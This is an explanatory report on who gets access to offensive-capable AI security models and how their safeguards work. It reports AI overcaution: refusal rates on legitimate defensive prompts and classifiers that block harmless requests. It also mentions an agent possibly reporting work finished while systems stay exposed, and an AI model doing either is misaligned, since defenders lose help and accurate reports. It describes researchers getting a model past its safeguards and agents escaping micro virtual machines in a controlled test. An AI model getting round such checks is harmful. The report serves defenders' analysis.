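# Who gets access to offensive-capable AI models for cybersecurity analysis

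## What can these models do, and why do defenders want them?

An offensive-capable AI model is one that can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and computer code and produce text and code on request. For security work, people usually run them as agents that open files, run programs, read the results and choose their next step, sometimes for hours. They are useful to attackers, and also to the people who protect computer systems, because much of that work is finding out what an attacker could do.

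A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. An exploit may appear years after the vulnerability does, because a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Copy Fail, a Linux vulnerability that became public in 2026, went through all the usual stages. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and its core, the kernel, controls memory and what each program may do. Ordinary users have limited rights, while the administrator account, "root", can do anything. The kernel keeps copies of files in memory, in what is called the page cache. According to copy.fail, the flaw's own website, an ordinary user could become root by writing four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read. Altering the cached copy of a program that runs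 with root's rights changes what the machine does without changing the file on disk.

The flaw was in the kernel for nine years. Voss traces it to three decisions by three teams, fifteen years apart, each correct on its own. A reviewer reading one piece of code at a time will miss this sort of flaw. Bugcrowd, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, says Xint Code, an AI system from the security firm Theori, found it in about an hour from a single prompt. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* gives the same time.

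The exploit that followed was a 732-byte Python script that worked on four major versions of Linux. Attacks of this type often depend on acting in the brief moment between two kernel operations, and copy.fail puts their usual success rate at 30 to 80% per attempt. The Copy Fail script did not depend on this timing and worked on every attempt.

People who find a flaw normally report it privately to the software's maintainers, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn of it. The maintainers triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, then either discarding the report or ranking it against everything else on their list. Copy Fail received a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-31431, and a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 ("High"). The maintainers then write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

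A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Each distribution of Linux (a packaged version from a company or community) has to build the patch into its own kernel, and each organisation then has to install the result. When Copy Fail became public, commenters in a programmers' forum thread titled *Copy Fail* complained that many distributions still had no fix, and quoted Red Hat's entry as "Moderate severity" and "Fix deferred". Forum comments can't show how long the delay lasted. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that attackers now use AI to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws, which makes any such delay more dangerous than it used to be.

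Models can now do most of this sequence. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline for Linux. Groups of agents called scouts and analysts look for vulnerabilities, and later stages confirm each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and generate a patch. Patching is probably the weakest of these skills. The Hacker News cited research in which two strong models from earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, struggled to fix a flaw completely or to avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI wrote in *Patch the Planet* (2026), its announcement of a programme for open-source maintainers, that "discovery alone does not protect users". Maintainers still have to judge each patch, and system owners still have to install it.

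### Why defence needs attack

Defenders always have more reported flaws than they have time to fix, and an exploit is the best evidence of which ones matter. Some commenters on the forum thought that distributions had ranked Copy Fail as a medium risk because an attacker must already have an account on the machine. A short script that gives any account root access on four distributions is a strong argument for ranking it higher. Similarly, in November 2026, OpenAI's newest security model re-examined known problems in the web browser Firefox and found that 30 of them were more severe than people had thought.

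An exploit is also the natural way to test a patch. An engineer runs it against the patched software, and if it still works, the patch has failed. Testing variations of the exploit matters too, because a patch can block one route to the flaw and leave another open.

A team that finds an unfamiliar malicious program on its network has to take it apart to learn what it steals, how it spreads and what it contacts. This malware analysis is a common part of incident response, which means establishing what an intruder did, removing the intruder and restoring the systems. In penetration testing, which happens before any intrusion, the owner of a system authorises someone to attack it within an agreed scope and report what worked. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* lists malware analysis, patch validation and penetration testing among the jobs for which OpenAI offers security professionals looser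 safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block risky requests.

Staying in scope matters when an AI model does penetration testing, because a tester that moves from the client's server into a stranger's has committed an intrusion, whatever the intention. So OpenAI trained its November model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In tests without any special safety instruction, the model did this in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. With such an instruction, it did so in every case. These are OpenAI's figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

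These capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both protection and harm. The request "write an exploit for this flaw" may come from a maintainer who wants to test a patch or from a criminal who wants to get into a hospital's systems, and the same code would answer both. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that they bring "new dual-use risks" as well as benefits for defence.

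*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the case for offence furthest. It argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders can predict them only by building and studying offensive agents of their own. But it proposes keeping those agents inside audited cyber ranges (closed networks for practice attacks) and passing on what they learn to agents that can only defend. Defenders as a group may therefore need offensive analysis without each of them needing to have the offensive model.

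### What the models could do in late 2026

These models' cybersecurity ability comes largely from their skill at programming. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first restricted model of this kind, found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model whose strength in security comes from its understanding of complex software. A company that makes its models better at programming should therefore expect them to become better at attack too, even if it doesn't want that.

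OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model, on 5 November 2026. It is from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released widely in September. The table gives scores for both and for earlier models, as reported by Neowin (*OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*), 凤凰网 and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (*OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

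| Test | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% (Neowin) |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1% (凤凰网) |
| Web applications | Find flaws without seeing the source code | GPT-6 Cyber 40.3%, GPT-6 Astra 32.0% (凤凰网) |
| RemoteExploitBench | Develop exploits for flaws in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins | GPT-6 Cyber 95%, GPT-6 Astra refused every task (InternetUA) |

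ExploitGym gives an agent an input that already triggers a vulnerability, and the agent has to extend it step by step into an attack. Like CyberGym, it doesn't test whether the agent can find an unknown flaw. Its 898 cases come from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, with various protections switched on or off. In the first published round, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

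Scores from different announcements are hard to compare. Neowin reported 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the 32.1% that OpenAI later gave for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. A newer model is unlikely to have lost that much skill, so the set-up probably changed. In the last row of the table, GPT-6 Astra scored nothing on RemoteExploitBench because its safeguards blocked the work, even though it had some of the extra permission that OpenAI grants to approved defenders. On web applications, where it did attempt the work, it came within nine points of the specialised model. The gap between the model that many people can use and the one that few can is therefore partly due to what each is permitted to do.

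In a single run, OpenAI's pipeline reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. The exploits gained administrator-level access and included at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same research tools, according to InternetUA, so nearly all of the increase came from the model rather than the tools.

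*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that a third of these flaws were already under public discussion. All 948 are local flaws, like Copy Fail, so an attacker must first have some foothold on the machine. *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the pipeline worked in isolated environments, where no security team was watching for an intruder or cutting off access. The run is good evidence that a model can write exploits in bulk, but much weaker evidence that a model could get into a well-watched company and stay there.

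Other findings go beyond local access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit for it. An attacker with network access to the database server could use the flaw to run code there. InternetUA reports that in a controlled attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents running on GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models chained several flaws to break out of micro virtual machines. Bugcrowd had recommended these small, isolated environments as protection against Copy Fail.

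GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, which earlier AI models had already checked. The figure counts flaws, not complete attacks on Firefox users. It is still worrying for anyone who relies on an older model, because someone with a newer one may find many flaws where the older one found none.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its internal risk framework. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model with suitable tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and invent new attacks on them, without a human directing every stage. As recently as August, The Hacker News wrote that AI systems still needed substantial human expertise for such work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model before Astra, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers along with the building blocks of an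 exploit, but OpenAI reported that it never assembled a full working attack on its own. In 2025, the company was still measuring progress by hacking contests, in which its models' scores rose from 27% in August to 76% in November.

### Who the defenders are

Large software makers, such as Apple, Microsoft and Google, write the products that others run, and they have security engineers who can repair their own code. Security vendors, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell monitoring and protection, so they can alert many customers to what they learn from one attack. Operators of critical infrastructure run banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. They mostly use software that other people wrote, often on equipment that they cannot easily switch off for an update. Local governments are in a similar position. They have tax records and emergency services to protect, usually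 with a small technical staff. Open-source maintainers look after code that anyone may use for free, and many of them are volunteers. OpenAI observed in *Patch the Planet* that many maintainers already have to sort through more reports in the same limited time. Its November run on Linux alone sent the kernel's developers 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes.

Many of these organisations are small teams with few or no full-time security staff, but they still have systems or software to protect. They need different things from a model than a software maker does. Bugcrowd's advice on Copy Fail ranged from an emergency response for machines shared by many customers to ordinary patching for single-tenant servers. To follow it, someone at a water utility has to know which kind of machine the utility has and whether the vulnerable part of the kernel is reachable. A model could help them work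 that out without writing an exploit.

Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners it named were large technology companies and security vendors, along with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and one bank, JPMorganChase. They included no local government, hospital or water utility. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

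OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if the wrong people used it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). The company says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it aims to equip trusted defenders before attackers use such capabilities at scale. It does this through access tiers that determine which models a customer may use and how many safeguards apply.

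## How do AI companies decide who gets in?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their general models to almost anyone who pays, with safeguards that block a lot of security work. Customers who need looser safeguards have to apply, and the company checks who they are, what they do and how well they protect their accounts. Both companies built these schemes during 2026, changed them several times and ended up with similar ones. Each has a lower tier for defensive work, which individuals can join, and a higher tier for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Above that, a smaller group gets the riskiest capabilities after a further review.

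Several entry conditions concern how people sign in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It is phishing-resistant when a fake login page cannot capture that proof, as with a physical security key. Single sign-on (SSO) puts all of an organisation's staff through one login that the employer controls. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model without anyone signing in, so a thief who copies it gets the same access as its owner.

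The table shows the tiers as of early December 2026. It draws on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* and the overview of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent scheme. Red teaming means imitating a real attacker to see how well an organisation copes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Models | Work the tier opens up | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Identity or business check, MFA, data retention |
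| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Same as Defense | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Proof of offensive work, phishing-resistant MFA, background checks, organisation-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Same as Defense | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | All Red Team security controls, plus SSO and a review with the US government |
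| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Incident response, malware analysis, testing patches | Identity or business check; a hardware key for individuals; internal use only |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | GPT-5.6 Cyber, plus general models including GPT-6 Astra | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Separate approval, SSO, internal use only |
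| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber | The same work as Red, on OpenAI's specialised November model | A further approval; by default, API access only from listed internet addresses |

Anthropic gives members of its lower tier, Defense, its strongest models but limits what they can do with them. OpenAI limits both what members of its lower tier, Blue, can do and which models they can do it with. Blue members can use GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models only as the general public does, because these models keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on looser safeguards for Blue members on Astra.

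### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic started with a small group it chose itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

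Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company selected partners whose code, if successfully attacked, could be the source of a catastrophe. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that had few members in the first group. Many were vendors whose software other organisations depend on. The announcement did not name the new members, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

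This test favours organisations whose software has a wide reach. A company that writes control software for thousands of water plants could pass it easily, while a town's water utility could not. That is a reasonable way to allocate scarce access, because fixing a flaw at the vendor protects every plant that installs the patch. But it does not help with flaws that a utility creates itself, such as a badly configured remote login. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many for the company to pick by hand.

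### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they were the same model, but Mythos lacked some of the safeguards. When a Fable user asked for something in a restricted area such as cybersecurity, Claude passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package and gets an answer from Opus.

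The split let Anthropic sell the model's general capabilities widely while limiting its security capabilities to a small group. At the time, that group included about 200 organisations, among them the US government, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Those that had used the preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

Being on the list did not guarantee steady access. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models for all Glasswing partners because the US government had ordered it to under export controls, the security news site Red Hot Cyber reported. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. A partner that relied on Mythos 5 for vulnerability scanning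 lost access for more than two weeks without having broken any rule.

### What became of the August promise

Anthropic had meanwhile been running a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), for people it had not picked for Glasswing. It grew out of the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, which came with classifiers that scan each request for risky content before the model can respond. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about application security, reports that a researcher found the programme when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to analyse a worm targeting Claude Code and linked to the application form.

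The early CVP had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's help page from the summer, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divides blocked requests into two categories. "Prohibited" work, such as writing ransomware, has almost no defensive use and stayed blocked even for members of the programme. "High-risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, was open to defenders who applied. The CVP could therefore give a defender outside Glasswing looser safeguards on the weaker models, but not access to Mythos.

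On 21 August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to change this "in the coming weeks", first by allowing more dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet and later by expanding Mythos-class access. It did both at once on 6 October, when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three current tiers, all of which included Mythos 5.1. The new programme absorbed Glasswing, whose members moved into the Specialized tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

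Anthropic kept its promise, at least in its rules. Before October, a volunteer who maintained open-source software could not get Mythos through the CVP, but can now apply for it there with a passport, a phone and a paid plan. In practice, access may be more limited. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November model, describes the users as "a set of vetted organizations" and does not mention individuals.

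Two days after the October relaunch, Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The company also announced a free scanning service for open-source projects.

### How OpenAI's tiers developed

OpenAI's scheme was open to individuals from the start. OpenAI launched it as Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Some early members joined because OpenAI's automated checks had cut off their access to the model and they had to verify their identity to regain it. OpenAI says in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers,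 that it hopes very few users will need to join.

In April, OpenAI set out to expand its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused less often and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only members with the highest level of verification could use it.

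In May, OpenAI showed what each access level permitted by giving models the same requests. The first was to write an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards declined and offered defensive alternatives, such as a version scanner. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and tested it against a vulnerable server it had set up. The second request was to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 refused even with Trusted Access, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and demonstrated it on a test service. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which contains these examples, says the company trained the specialised model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

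Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red followed on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Blue gave members GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Red added a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with Blue.

Blue access made almost no difference when OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, The Stack reported. These figures don't measure the malware analysis and patch testing for which OpenAI designed the Blue tier, so it may still be useful to a team that never needs to build an attack.

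When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it added a requirement that Red organisations get separate approval for the model.

### Applying as an individual

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for rewards) can apply this way, but only for Defense Access.

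Individuals can apply to OpenAI only for Daybreak Blue, although the company acknowledges that a few people have Red access as exceptions. Applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and email recovery. Someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may permanently lose the account. Yubico, which makes such keys, said in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that existing members had until 1 September to comply, while OpenAI's overview gives 1 October. Meeting every requirement does not guarantee approval.

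These checks verify identity better than intent, so both companies also monitor what members do after admission.

### Applying as an organisation

To get Defense Access, an organisation gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, describes its work and confirms that it has the required security controls. It does not have to prove a track record. Anthropic says this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access.

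Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team can use a recognised certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year to show that its organisation takes security seriously. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide proof of skill, such as professional certifications or published research. A commercial testing firm can rely on an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can document recent work.

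An organisation does not qualify for access by hiring outside testers, and Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply instead. This makes sense for security because the people who run the attacks are the ones who need vetting. It also means that a local government without its own red team has to find and pay an approved firm.

An organisation seeking access from OpenAI first fills in an intake form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately decides which tiers the organisation may use. According to OpenAI's guide, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the looser safeguards are not enabled by default, and an administrator has to turn them on for particular users or projects. The guide suggests checking the set-up by asking the model for the same React exploit that OpenAI used in its May demonstration. A refusal may mean that access is wrongly configured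 or that the tier doesn't allow the request.

Neither company sells admission, and OpenAI states that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee Daybreak access. Under Anthropic's scheme, how a customer buys the models can still hinder access. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can currently join only if they have an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged requests that the programme normally requires. On other cloud services, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval, and customers with a committed contract must complete an extra form.

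The companies give only general accounts of how they weigh an application. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic may turn away an organisation if its main business is not defensive or if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A hospital that wants to protect only itself may find that last criterion harder to meet than a security vendor with thousands of customers would, though OpenAI does not say how much it counts.

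### What members agree to

Members of both schemes may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic's approvals are narrower still. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to one applicant, limited the looser safeguards to one account and to the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic would monitor those uses and could narrow or revoke the approval if the activity went beyond them. The email was sent under the old single-level programme, but approval still covers only the organisation that applied.

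Some work is off limits to everyone. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. OpenAI prohibits any activity that compromises a system without authorisation or goes beyond the permission given. Both companies acknowledge that members can also get refusals on permitted work.

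Neither company lets members pass on their access freely. By default, Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to do security work for clients needs a second approval for each service, and the clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from using their access to serve customers, and sends companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

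Data retention is a harder condition for some defenders to accept. Anthropic normally stores members' requests to detect misuse. But a security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, and those records would be very useful to a thief. The first application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had a zero data retention agreement, under which the company does not store their requests. Organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now join for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI treats retention as a separate agreement. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally need an additional safety system called Private Safety Processing.

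The security conditions keep getting stricter. Anthropic's Defense members can currently use any form of MFA and must replace their API keys every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they will need phishing-resistant MFA and can no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that programs use short-lived credentials to prove their identity instead. These rules guard against account theft, which would give a criminal access to Mythos with looser safeguards. For an organisation without security staff, meeting these conditions could take longer than the application.

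Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the summer, it had an appeals form and said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Anthropic now tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI asks members to contact support if a clearly defensive request fails.

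### Two philosophies that have moved closer

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about who should get these models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and limited it to the Glasswing partners. OpenAI wanted to verify as many defenders as it could. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

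By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing selective access as a strategy the leading developers were converging on. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and were now also competing on access to models. Later events support that description. Anthropic has added Mythos to the CVP, which individuals can join, while OpenAI has put its specialised November model behind two approvals. By deciding which Red organisations get GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI is also giving those it selects a competitive advantage, at least for a time.

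Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about what makes access dangerous. In its August announcement, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model, and that giving them only a patch or an alert is much less risky. That argument supports giving most people only the model's output and letting users Anthropic has vetted direct the model themselves. OpenAI puts more weight on knowing who the user is. In May it wrote that it expected access to broaden as its checks on identity, approved uses and misuse improved.

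Outsiders cannot easily judge how well either approach works. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, and OpenAI's overview and onboarding guide give no review times. Neither company's guidance for applicants includes how many people apply, how many are rejected or how long they actually wait. Without those figures for each type of organisation, outsiders cannot tell whether a volunteer maintainer or a rural hospital has the same chance of admission as a large security vendor.

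## What legitimate security work do the safeguards block?

Most people who defend computer systems have not joined either company's programme, so they use models with the standard safeguards. These block a lot of work that both attackers and defenders do. The model itself or a separate filter can block a request, even a legitimate one. Approval for a programme may switch off the filter without changing how the model behaves.

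### How refusals happen

During training, AI companies reward a model for declining dangerous requests. The model may then answer a request for an exploit with an apology or a safer suggestion. OpenAI calls this a model-level refusal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check both users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI's filters can slow a request down or send it to another model instead of blocking it. A program that calls the model automatically may receive only an error code.

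In July, Anthropic published the rules for the classifiers on Fable 5, its public model at the time. The rules divide security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
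| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart, installing patches | Allow |

Even the prohibited category contains some defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques such as hiding from antivirus software, for instance to test whether their own monitoring would detect it. It blocks these techniques anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

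Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

The June export controls, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, led Anthropic to block still more. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and regarded the work as routine defence. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier also flags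 more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A company in this position has good reason to block too much, because a wrongly blocked request usually leads to no more than a complaint, while one report of Fable doing more than it should led to Anthropic's two newest models being offline for over two weeks.

Under the rule about finding flaws, Fable may help open-source maintainers find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but its classifiers aim to block the search for flaws that only Fable could find. Maintainers would most want a stronger model for finding those flaws. Anthropic's reason is that an attacker with the same help would learn of flaws that nobody else had found.

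Legitimate and malicious requests often can't be told apart by their wording. Someone who finds an unfamiliar malicious program on a hospital's network may ask how its persistence mechanism works, meaning how it survives a restart. A criminal writing a similar program may ask the same question.

### The *Defensive Refusal Bias* study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people who really are defending a system. The researchers, from Scale AI, used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation had one request and one answer.

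The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The Llama model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Refusal rates also varied with the wording and the task. In the table below, system hardening means changing a system's settings to give attackers fewer ways in.

| Type of prompt | Refused |
|---|---|
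| Contains an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no offensive term | 11.2% |
| States authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Does not state authorisation | 11.6% |
| Contains an offensive term and states authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
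| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers then tested whether the models were only reacting to certain words. They trained small programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of offensive terms or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. Another, which used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning, scored 0.827. The models were therefore probably responding to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests. This is more sophisticated than a list of banned words, but it still blocks defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them.

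Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why telling a model that work is authorised might backfire. The justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. They also warn that refusals could do more damage when an AI agent handles an incident alone. A person can see that a request has failed and do the work by hand, but an agent may report the job as finished while the system is still exposed.

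The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. The researchers used a program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals. When three of them checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%, so they treat their published rates as upper bounds. The figure for malware analysis may be especially inflated, because one of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file.

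Most of the comparisons also show only correlation. The paper describes the prompts with and without offensive terms as "semantically equivalent", but they were different requests from different moments in the competition, and students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things. One refused prompt in the appendix asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team. Refusing to write that tool for a stranger was not clearly a mistake.

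The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained an offensive term and that about ten of these were also labelled as stating authorisation, so the 50.0% rate represents roughly five refusals. The authorisation label also covered phrases such as "our network" and "competition", which don't claim permission.

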